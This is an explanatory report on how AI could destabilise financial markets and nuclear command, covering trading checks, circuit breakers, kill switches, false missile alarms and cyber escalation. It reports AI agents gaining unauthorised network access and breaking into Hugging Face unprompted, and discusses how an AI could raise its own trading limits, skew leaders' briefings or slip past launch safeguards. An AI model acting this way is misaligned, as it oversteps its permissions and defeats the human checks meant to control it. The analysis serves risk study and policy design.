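A broker can stop a bad order before it reaches the market. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check every order first. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker must block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit limit or whose price or size looks like a mistake. If an electronic system handles the order, the checks must be automatic. They must also be under the broker's "direct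 and exclusive control", so customers can't loosen their own limits.

An order has to wait for the broker's check, so an AI can't get past the check by acting quickly. The check is weaker against an AI that the broker runs itself, because an agent with administrator access to the firm's network might be able to raise its own limits. OpenAI's agents gained that kind of access to OpenAI's research network in July 2026.

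*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires similar checks, as well as a kill function that immediately cancels all of a firm's unfilled orders on every exchange. Firms must also have a throttle that disables a trading strategy after a set number of runs, until a designated employee turns it back on. The throttle probably protects better against a faulty AI than the kill function, because it stops the trading even if nobody has noticed a fault.

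A kill function does nothing until a person or program decides to use it. The EU rule requires an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight Capital's faulty program made about 1,500 trades a second, so it would have made more than 7,000 in that time. A kill function also cancels only unfilled orders, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had already bought.

An intruder might disable the firm's own kill function, but the exchange has one too. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's waiting orders if the member can't do so itself or if a regulator has suspended the member. The exchange can do this even if the AI controls the firm's whole network, as long as someone at the exchange or the regulator knows there is a problem.

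Firms don't always follow the rules. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight lost control of its program, and Mondaq reports that Knight paid a penalty to settle charges of violating it. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists failings such as exempting some types of order from price checks and setting unreasonable capital limits.

Even perfect compliance with Rule 15c3-5 would leave two gaps. The rule doesn't cover most futures, which have separate rules, and the 2010 crash began in futures. Limits on each customer also can't stop many customers from making the same trades at once. The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation held only $30,000 of shares each, so their orders would probably have passed any reasonable check.

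### Pauses across the market

After the Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, American exchanges agreed to halt trading at the same time in a severe fall. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at the SEC's request, describes the current rules, which compare the S&P 500 with its previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither pause applies after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. In May 2010 the lowest threshold was 10%, so the Dow's fall of about 9% did not trigger a halt.

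A central data system receives a new value for the index every second. When the value crosses a threshold, the system alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in more than 9,000 securities. No official has to approve the halt, and a trading agent can't opt out of it.

The halt depends on an index calculated by one company, S&P Dow Jones Indices. An intruder who could falsify the index might close the market for no reason or keep it open through a crash. The data system can switch between three feeds if one fails, but this would not help if the company's calculation were wrong. The Working Group therefore recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the index, and the company said it intended to arrange this.

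A second rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, protects individual shares. It sets a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes, normally 5% either way for large companies, and exchanges can't execute trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Had this rule existed in 2010, Accenture's shares could not have traded at one cent. The SEC has also banned the token bids that made such a price possible. But when selling is slow, the band moves down with the average price, so the pause never started in Wang and Saxena's simulated headline crashes.

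### The halts of March 2020

The current market-wide thresholds were first triggered when COVID-19 spread. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and the halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened. Each time, every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. A halt can give buyers time to arrive, but it doesn't change the news that made people sell. Prices fell further after all four halts, and on 16 March the index closed 12% down.

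The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its own members run the system it was judging, and large trading firms advised it. A separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, also found that the halts helped, with investors buying more of the shares that had fallen hardest. But prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced support for short-term debt markets two days later, so the halts alone can't explain the calm that eventually followed.

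In 2020, the stock exchanges stopped trading automatically, but staff at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, halted it by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. That call was the slowest part of the system. CME halted trading about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The delay did little damage, but it would matter much more in a crash as fast as the one in 2010. CME's own automatic pause might start first in such a crash.

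### Why China withdrew its halts

China introduced market-wide trading halts on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both thresholds. It reached both again on 7 January, and the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism from the next day. Its spokesman denied that the halts were the main cause of the slump but admitted that the mechanism's "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

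Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who fear being locked in rush to sell before a halt, which makes the halt more likely. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for this effect in second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a threshold, the chance of a further fall and ordinary price volatility hardly changed, but sudden price jumps became more likely, and traders demanded more liquidity while the supply stayed about the same. The researchers found no link between jumps and the thresholds in a comparison period before the halts existed. This is fairly good evidence of a magnet effect, but the halt rule was in force for only four trading days.

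The American evidence is mostly against a magnet effect. The Working Group found none at the 7% or 13% thresholds in March 2020. On 11 March, for example, the index fell 6.07% and then rose again before reaching the first threshold. WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts.

The spacing of the thresholds may explain much of the difference. After China's first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop all trading until the next day. The United States had a similar experience in October 1997, when its thresholds were also low and close together.

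| Market | First halt | Second halt | Trading time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% fall | about 7% fall | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% fall | 7% fall | less than 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% fall | 7% fall | about 1 minute |
| US, four days in March 2020 | 7% fall | 13% fall | second halt never reached |

China's thresholds were also low for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, noted that the thresholds would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015.

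AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because a language model can read the exchange's rules and infer that it should sell before others do. No experiment described here has tested this. MIT Sloan describes a mathematical model of investors, without AI, in which volatility rises sharply as prices approach a threshold.

Halts can also move the selling elsewhere. A fund that must raise cash during a halt can't sell its American shares, so it may sell bonds or foreign shares instead, lowering those prices too. The trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* notes that the coordinated US halts don't apply before the market opens or in extended hours. Futures have their own price limits at night, but AI agents that trade around the clock will often be active when the main safeguard is off.

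### Repairing the damage

If the halts come too late, officials can cancel some of the trades. In March 2020, US options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after halts had begun. Cancellation works well for obvious errors, such as a share sold for one cent, and it doesn't require any AI's agreement. It is much less useful when thousands of agents have sold at low but believable prices. Cancelling those trades would punish the buyers who helped stop the fall and might make them less willing to buy next time.

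A clearing house protects the market when a trading firm can't pay. Suppose a firm fails owing 100 and had posted 70 in collateral. The clearing house takes the remaining 30 first from the firm's own contribution to a shared default fund, then from some of its own capital, and then from the other members' contributions. This money is set aside in advance, so the clearing house can use it without first finding the cause of the failure. But clearing houses generally plan for the failure of only their one or two largest members. Several large firms that relied on the same faulty model could fail together and exhaust the fund. Clearing houses also demand more collateral when prices swing, which can force healthy firms to sell assets.

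Central banks can supply far more money. As Cecchetti and colleagues explain, they can lend to sound institutions that are short of cash, buy assets in an important market that has run out of buyers, and provide foreign currency to one another. Some now lend to other financial firms as well as banks. The Bank of England, for instance, opened an emergency facility for such firms in January 2025.

These powers don't depend on an AI's cooperation, but officials usually need hours or days to use them. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that central banks might have to respond much faster, and might even use AI to manage their lending faster than people can. That would help in a fast run on sound banks, but it would also give attackers a new target, because false data could lead the AI to lend to the wrong institutions or refuse the right ones.

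### A kill switch for faulty AI models

In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked whether markets need new controls, comparable to circuit breakers and kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. She raised this as a question for further work rather than a firm proposal. But she also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic", which makes some automatic control hard to avoid.

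A switch that stopped only the AI agents, like the freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation, could work better than an ordinary halt because other traders could keep buying. But to use it, a regulator would have to recognise that AI was causing the fall and know which orders to block. The EU rule requires firms to be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader or client, but not to the language model the algorithm may use. If agents at ten brokers all used the same faulty model, their orders might look unrelated.

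A regulator could skip the diagnosis and set the switch to trigger when prices fall, as in the simulation. The regulator would still have to know which orders came from AI agents, and might block some that were helping. Some of Wang and Saxena's Gemini agents bought after prices fell, so switching them off could have made a crash worse.

People in finance disagree about how urgent this is. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that AI trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. A week later, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that professional traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. The traders may be right about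 large investment firms, but Robinhood's customers are already using agents.

### Making the system harder to break

Some safeguards, such as limits on borrowing, don't have to be fast because they are in place before anything goes wrong. In the earlier example of three funds with leverage of five, each unit sold lowered the price by 0.1%, and the first round of forced selling caused a larger fall than the original shock. If the funds had leverage of three, each fall would be 0.001 × 2 × 300 = 0.6 times the size of the one before, instead of 1.2 times. This would be true whether a person, a simple program or a general AI had caused the first fall.

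In a December 2025 report, Cecchetti and colleagues say they think existing tools are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them. They suggest recalibrating how much capital and liquidity financial firms must hold, and making circuit breakers apply more broadly and trigger more often. They warn that badly designed trading halts could destabilise prices near the threshold that triggers them or drive trading to other countries. They also want AI providers to bear some of the losses their products cause, though they note that this would first require clear rules on who is legally responsible.

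In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. They cover boards' responsibilities, testing, human oversight, and cyber and supplier risks, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB planned to publish a final version in October, according to Simmonds's *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption*. In its consultation, the FSB (2026) asked whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI. The practices should make accidents like Knight's less likely, but they protect less well against herding, which can happen even when every firm is well run.

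Breeden asked whether banks need "enhanced recovery options" for cyberattacks. A bank might keep a completely separate backup system, or rebuild its main one quickly on empty machines. Another bank might also take over its basic functions, so that customers could still get cash and make payments. Her model was Ukraine's 2022 Power Banking programme, in which banks prepared a shared network of branches to serve customers during wartime blackouts.

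A takeover like this could prevent a run even if the damaged bank needed weeks to repair its computers. It would also work without the attacker's cooperation, as long as the rescuing bank's systems didn't share the same flaw. But a cyberattack, unlike a blackout, may damage the bank's records. The rescuing bank would need a recent copy of every customer's balance, stored where the attacker could not have changed it, before it could safely pay anyone.

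## Could an AI cause a nuclear launch?

An AI could cause a nuclear launch by sending the order itself, by creating or endorsing a false warning of an attack, or by steering a leader's choice through its advice. Sending the order is probably the hardest of these in the United States, because the AI would have to get past codes, locks and several people. If a false warning or bad advice led the President to give a genuine order, the AI would not have to get past any of them.

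### Sending a launch order

An AI that broke into the communications network could send a correctly formatted launch order, but crews would reject it if it didn't match their sealed codes. Imitating the President's voice also wouldn't be enough without the codes from his card.

Hays explains that the United States also divides critical information so that no one person knows enough to arm or launch a weapon. An AI that tricked one officer into revealing everything they knew would still lack part of what it needed. Most American nuclear weapons have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. The designers made the process slower to leave time for a last human check.

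Some of the links are hard to reach from outside. Submerged submarines receive orders by very low-frequency radio, which passes through seawater, so an AI would need a suitable transmitter as well as the codes. Land-based missiles are a little more exposed because aircrews can launch them remotely if the control centres on the ground are out of action. People still have to send the command, but a missile that accepts remote commands could in principle accept a forged one.

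Modernisation could weaken these barriers by putting more software into them. The American system consists of more than 200 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), an account of a workshop with officials and researchers. Hays warns that AI-driven automation could introduce new weaknesses if an attacker corrupted the software that controls arming. But an order sent over a digital link can still require two people to turn keys. The risk would rise most if engineers let one program both check an order and act on it.

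An AI might find it easier to block a launch order than to forge one. Someone at the workshop suggested that an AI agent might take over and prevent a launch. However, a leader who expected to lose contact with the missiles might decide to fire them sooner.

Even if an AI set off a single nuclear weapon, a nuclear war wouldn't necessarily follow. Podvig (2025), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, considers accidents that could have led to an unintended detonation and concludes that most would probably not have caused nuclear escalation. Many people who study nuclear risk worry more about a false warning of a large attack.

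### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Missile warning systems have given false alarms since they were first built. In October 1960, echoes from the moon triggered a missile attack warning at an American radar in Greenland. Officers quickly realised it was false.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning also appeared at three other command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would direct a nuclear war, though he wasn't on board.

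Software that simulated a Soviet attack for testing caused the false alarm, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The simulation had somehow reached the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The alarm ended when officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

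The next year's false alarms came from a computer that regularly sent other command centres the number of missiles NORAD had detected, normally "000". On 3 June 1980 it replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages showed 2 and then 200 missiles coming from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off the alert because the sensors showed nothing unusual. The error returned on 6 June while NORAD was running the computers to find its cause, and the bomber force responded again. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip and badly designed messages, but NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

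Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, describes one of these alarms in his memoirs. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at 3 a.m. that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and in a second call that there were 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the details are less certain than those in the documents.

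Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the Americans would have attacked with far more than five missiles. He also doubted the satellite system. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing. Russia Matters reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches, and that the Soviet Union later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

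The common description of Petrov as the man who saved the world is probably an overstatement. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, reports Podvig's view that Petrov is unlikely to have prevented a strike single-handedly, since others would have had to accept the warning before anyone launched. The false alarm still came at a bad time, when relations between the Soviet Union and the West were very tense and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

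After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that another malfunction might cause a false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The record supports him so far, because people have checked each false alarm against an independent source. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident, arguing that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. One side's response could also alarm the other. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction in 1980, an American official could only express hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good.

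### How many minutes a leader has

In Gates's account, Brzezinski knew that the President would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Detecting the missile, checking the warning, reaching the President and sending the order take up the rest of the flight time. After another false alarm about a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, Brzezinski's military assistant William Odom said it made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

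These limits apply only if the leader wants to launch on warning, before the first warhead lands. The usual reason for doing so is that the attack could destroy land-based missiles in their silos. Odom argued against this option in a 1979 memorandum released by the National Security Archive (2019). He wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the American missiles were under attack, and that the planned response would hit "empty Soviet silos" because the Soviet missiles would already have been launched.

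A country with a second-strike capability can retaliate after absorbing an attack, so it doesn't need to launch early. The United States relies on hidden submarines for this capability. AI might eventually make them easier to find, which would put more pressure on leaders to launch early. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials disagree about how soon this could happen. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, doesn't think it is close. Chris McGuire, formerly of the State Department, says the United States can't count on its submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years.

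### Why a good warning system can still mislead

Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack has a one in a million chance of happening on any given day, that sensors catch 99% of attacks, and that one day in 10,000 brings a false alarm. In 100 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, of which the sensors would catch 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

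The same calculation in probabilities is:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm) ≈ (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

If engineers cut false alarms to one day in 100,000, there would be about 1,000 of them in the same period, and an alarm would still be only about 9% likely to be real. A change in the political situation can affect that likelihood far more. In a crisis that raised the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000, an alarm from the original system would be about 91% likely to be real.

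| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Days with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Peacetime, better system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |
| Peacetime, two independent systems agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 99% |

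The last row shows why American planners want both satellites and radars to confirm an attack. If two systems each give a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and never for the same reason, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days on average. But this protection depends on the systems staying independent. The 1979 fault was in the computers between the sensors and the screens, and an AI that merged satellite and radar data would also sit between them. If officers saw only the merged result, a single error could make it look as though both sensors had detected missiles, and the probability that the attack was real could fall from 99% back towards 1%.

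The improved system in the second row would give a false alarm about once in 274 years. Most officers would never see one in their careers, and would come to trust the system. Yet about ten out of eleven alarms in peacetime would be false. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Here it would lead officers to assume that an alarm was probably real because the system is rarely wrong.

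Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted research showing that people follow a machine's instructions even when they have obvious reasons not to. The participants also worried that officers who rely on AI will lose the skills they need to question it. Petrov had reason to doubt the alarm in 1983 because he knew the satellite system was unreliable. A more reliable system might not have raised the false alarm, but if it had, he might have believed it.

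In a crisis, the same habit of doubt could lead officers to dismiss a real attack. If an alarm had a 91% chance of being real, they would have good reason to take it seriously, although about one in eleven such alarms would still be false. The example assumes that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis than in peacetime, but they might well be more frequent if both sides were moving forces and interfering with each other's sensors.

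### Could AI make warnings more reliable?

Better software could have prevented some of the past false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how AI could help, such as by comparing the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or by detecting unusual readings that may come from a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile.

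McGuire argues in the ChinaTalk interview that AI would greatly help early warning, and that banning it throughout NC3 would be a mistake. Vaddi adds that AI could sort the information a few minutes faster than people do, giving the President more time to think. This argument is strong when the President might otherwise have only three minutes.

A better warning system may not lower the overall risk if people become more likely to act on its alarms. If AI cuts false alarms tenfold but people become ten times as likely to act on each one, the risk of acting on a false alarm stays the same. Nobody can measure how much more likely people would be to act on a warning of nuclear attack. Engineers can test the software on missile tests and space launches, but they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on. They also can't be sure how it would handle something new. In 1983, a Soviet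 satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles because it hadn't been designed for those conditions.

An enemy could also cause a false alarm deliberately, by feeding false data into the warning system or tampering with the data used to train its AI. An ordinary false alarm rate counts accidents, so it is a poor measure of this risk. A general AI with access to the warning network could wait for a crisis, when people would be most likely to believe an alarm. It would still have to deceive different kinds of sensors at once, unless it could get into the software that combines their data.

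According to the workshop's account, the United States could gain decision time in other ways, such as by no longer planning to launch on warning. That would give the President far more time than faster software could, but it would mean accepting that an attack might destroy many of the land-based missiles.

### Steering the leader's choice

An AI could make a false alarm more convincing without tampering with the warning system. Suppose its intelligence summaries led the President to believe the daily chance of attack was one in 1,000, when it was actually one in a million. The alarm in the earlier example, which was about 1% likely to be real, would then seem about 91% likely to be real.

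The AI wouldn't need an official role in nuclear decisions to have this effect. Shanahan (2025), a retired US general who led early Pentagon work on AI, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* about AI in the ordinary intelligence and military systems around NC3. For instance, an image-recognition program might label a truck as a missile launcher, and a language model might then include that claim in a summary. By the time the claim reached the President, nobody in the room might know that it came from an AI. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options.

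The President would have advisers on the line, and some of them might object. But if they had all read the same AI-generated summary, their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right, because a single error in the summary could mislead them all.

An AI that recommends options could have a more direct influence. Vaddi suggests that such a system might show a President which targets matter less, or which ones other weapons have already destroyed. Even an accurate list can make a leader more likely to order a strike if it describes six ways to attack in detail and covers waiting in one line. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop agreed that researchers need to know more about how people respond to the order and wording of such options.

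Faster AI briefings could also leave the President less time to decide, although their supporters expect the opposite. If AI prepares a briefing in two minutes instead of five, the President gains three minutes to think, but only if nobody uses the time saved to demand a faster decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting where a panelist argued that slow human diplomacy can itself calm a crisis, because it gives both sides time to hold back.

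Agahi uses an example from conventional war to warn against trusting AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. On 28 February 2026, during the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people. The example is only indirect evidence about nuclear decisions, which involve more senior people and far fewer targets but may allow less time for checking.

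Vaddi argues for keeping the choice with the President mainly because using nuclear weapons is "inherently a political decision". A computer might estimate how many missiles a strike would destroy, but the President also has to judge whether the enemy would surrender or keep fighting. He points out that the United States could have let a computer execute its war plans long ago, without modern AI, and chose not to. This is a good argument against automating the decision, but a President could still make it on the basis of a misleading briefing.

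No public evidence shows that an AI has steered a nuclear decision. Researchers have asked language models to play national leaders in simulated crises. These simulations show what the models choose, but they don't test whether a model can persuade a president.

### How far AI has entered nuclear command

The answer depends partly on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2025 that the United States already used older, rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, including to combine data for early warning. The Federation said the country was probably exploring machine learning, but it was unclear whether generative AI was also under consideration. Shanahan wrote the same year that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). He may have meant newer kinds of AI,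 which would make the two accounts easier to reconcile.

Much of the American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system is too old to run modern AI. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattacks, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for planning and intelligence in Iran.

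This is reassuring about launch authority, but much less so about the President's briefings. Shanahan fears that AI used outside NC3, including for planning and intelligence analysis, will shape nuclear decisions. Some satellites also serve both nuclear and other systems, which blurs the line between them. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

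Far less is known about Russia and China. Russia inherited a partly automated launch system, Perimeter, from the Soviet Union, but little public evidence shows whether Russia has added modern AI. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover the software that informs those humans. According to Vaddi, how each country is integrating AI into its military is a well-kept secret.

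Secrecy can be dangerous even if a country has automated very little. If a government wrongly believes that its rival's warning sensors are connected directly to missiles, it may expect an immediate launch in a crisis and prepare to strike first.

### Why a state might automate its response

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter in the 1980s because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. The National Security Archive describes the system as semi-automatic. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

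As historians understand it, Perimeter kept a few people involved in the launch decision. It was meant to guarantee retaliation. Because it required nuclear explosions to be detected, it was less vulnerable to a false radar or satellite warning than launch on warning would be. It could also have made Soviet leaders more willing to wait, because they knew their deaths would not prevent a response. But it left the decision to very few people, who would have had little way to check what had happened.

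McGuire thinks Russia has more reason than the United States to automate, because its leaders are less confident that their officers would carry out a launch order. American planners expect their crews to obey, and have prepared several ways to send orders if an attack kills the President. He argues that automation would add a lot of risk for the United States and bring very little benefit.

A state might also automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. An enemy may doubt that a leader would choose a war that destroys both countries, but has less reason to doubt a machine that the leader can't stop. That also makes the machine dangerous, because the leader couldn't stop it after a false alarm. *Out of the Loop* (2025), a study by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that Shanahan lists, examines how dangerous it would be to use automated nuclear systems this way.

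General AI could make automation more tempting by handling situations that Perimeter's simple conditions do not cover. It would also be harder to test, because engineers can list every combination of conditions that would activate a simple system but not everything a language model might infer from confused reports.

### How far a nuclear war could go

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that it was possible but would be extremely difficult, and that nuclear war was an unlikely way for it to happen. They considered pandemics a bigger threat. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he still worries more about nuclear war than about AI wiping out humanity.

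A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would not cause extinction, because more than seven billion people would survive. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop expected even a small number of nuclear explosions to have massive effects on health and the climate.

How a nuclear war started would probably affect its size. An accidental explosion might stay a single explosion if both governments recognised it as an accident. A President who believed that 2,200 missiles were on their way would have much more reason to order a large strike, and the other side would then face a real attack.

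## How could a cyberattack or fast-moving conventional war turn nuclear?

A cyberattack or conventional war between two nuclear-armed states could turn nuclear, even without a false missile warning, if one of them wrongly concludes that the other is trying to disable its nuclear forces. Strategists call this "inadvertent escalation", meaning an increase in the scale or kind of force that results from an action nobody meant to be escalatory. AI could make this more likely even if it has no role in launch systems or nuclear decisions, because it can break into networks, choose targets for conventional strikes and search for hidden missiles.

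### Satellites and networks with two jobs

Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, satellites or networks, so an attack on one also hits the other. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles but also detect conventional ones, which gives regional missile defences time to prepare.

In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that in a war in Europe, Russia might attack American early-warning satellites only to get its conventional missiles past the defences. But a country planning a nuclear strike would also want to blind those satellites first, so American officers might think a nuclear strike was coming.

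Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, calls this mistake "misinterpreted warning". He describes a second pressure, the "damage-limitation window". The United States plans to reduce the harm from a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before they are launched, which requires working warning and communication systems. If those systems seemed about to fail, US leaders might want to carry out the plan while they still could. Acton thinks it would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but political leaders might not fully understand that.

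Hacking creates more chances for error. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains that it is often hard to tell spying from preparation for an attack. In a crisis, analysts who find malicious code may not have time to work out what it does. Even if they find that it only copies data, the intruder could use the same flaw to install something destructive. Code meant for a conventional network can also spread into a nuclear one by accident. If a nuclear communications computer breaks down on its own, its operators may blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be blamed.

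Similarly, an AI agent sent to spy on an air-defence network could plausibly stray into nuclear systems before its operators noticed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. The nuclear scenario is conjecture, and Acton points out that nuclear networks are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere.

The danger also depends on the network's design, according to Schneider (2026) in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. If all the data pass through a few large hubs, an enemy fighting a conventional war has a strong reason to attack one, and its loss would blind the nuclear forces as well as the conventional ones. Letting the data take many routes makes each target less valuable, but it also makes the network more complicated and accidents harder to foresee.

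The United States has many more sensors than it did during the Cold War, so losing any one of them matters less. But it increasingly sends their data to large shared processing centres, partly so that AI can analyse the data together. Schneider's argument implies that these centres could become the most dangerous targets. She has not tested her argument against real attacks on nuclear networks, because there is almost no public evidence about such attacks.

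### Blaming the wrong country

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. An AI that attacked a military network on its own could cause the same confusion about who was responsible.

To identify a hacker, investigators compare the attack's code and servers with those from earlier attacks, look at when the hacker was active, and ask who had a motive. Spies or intercepted messages may reveal who gave the order.

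Much of this evidence would mislead investigators if an AI had acted alone. The AI might use tools that anyone can download, and spies could not intercept an order to attack because nobody would have given one. OpenAI's agents launched some of their attacks from an application they had hijacked, so a victim who traced the connection would first have found the application's innocent owner. An agent built on a Chinese open-weight model might leave traces that wrongly point to China.

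Attribution can also take weeks. The US government publicly blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures 25 days after the attack came to light in November 2014. Hackers disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe on the day Russia invaded in February 2022, and the United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia 75 days later. Governments may privately identify an attacker much sooner. But even OpenAI, which had its agents' records, needed nine days to connect the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

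A government could truthfully deny involvement, but its rival would have little reason to believe it. In 2014, Russia falsely denied that the soldiers without insignia who seized Crimea were its own. The victim may also have trouble proving its case. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) notes that publishing the evidence could expose an unrepaired flaw or reveal how the victim detects intruders.

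Sukin and Hedgecock asked cadets at the US Military Academy how they would respond to various attacks. The cadets were more likely to favour escalation when the attacker could deny responsibility, but they chose less intense forms of it. Cadets don't make these decisions, but the result suggests that a false accusation is more likely to start a limited conflict than a nuclear war. If the states involved have nuclear weapons, that conflict could then lead to attacks on satellites and networks that their nuclear forces share with their conventional forces.

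An AI's attack would be most dangerous during a crisis, because the victim may not have time to wait for investigators to finish, as it could in peacetime. A crisis is also when governments are likely to have the most agents at work in each other's networks.

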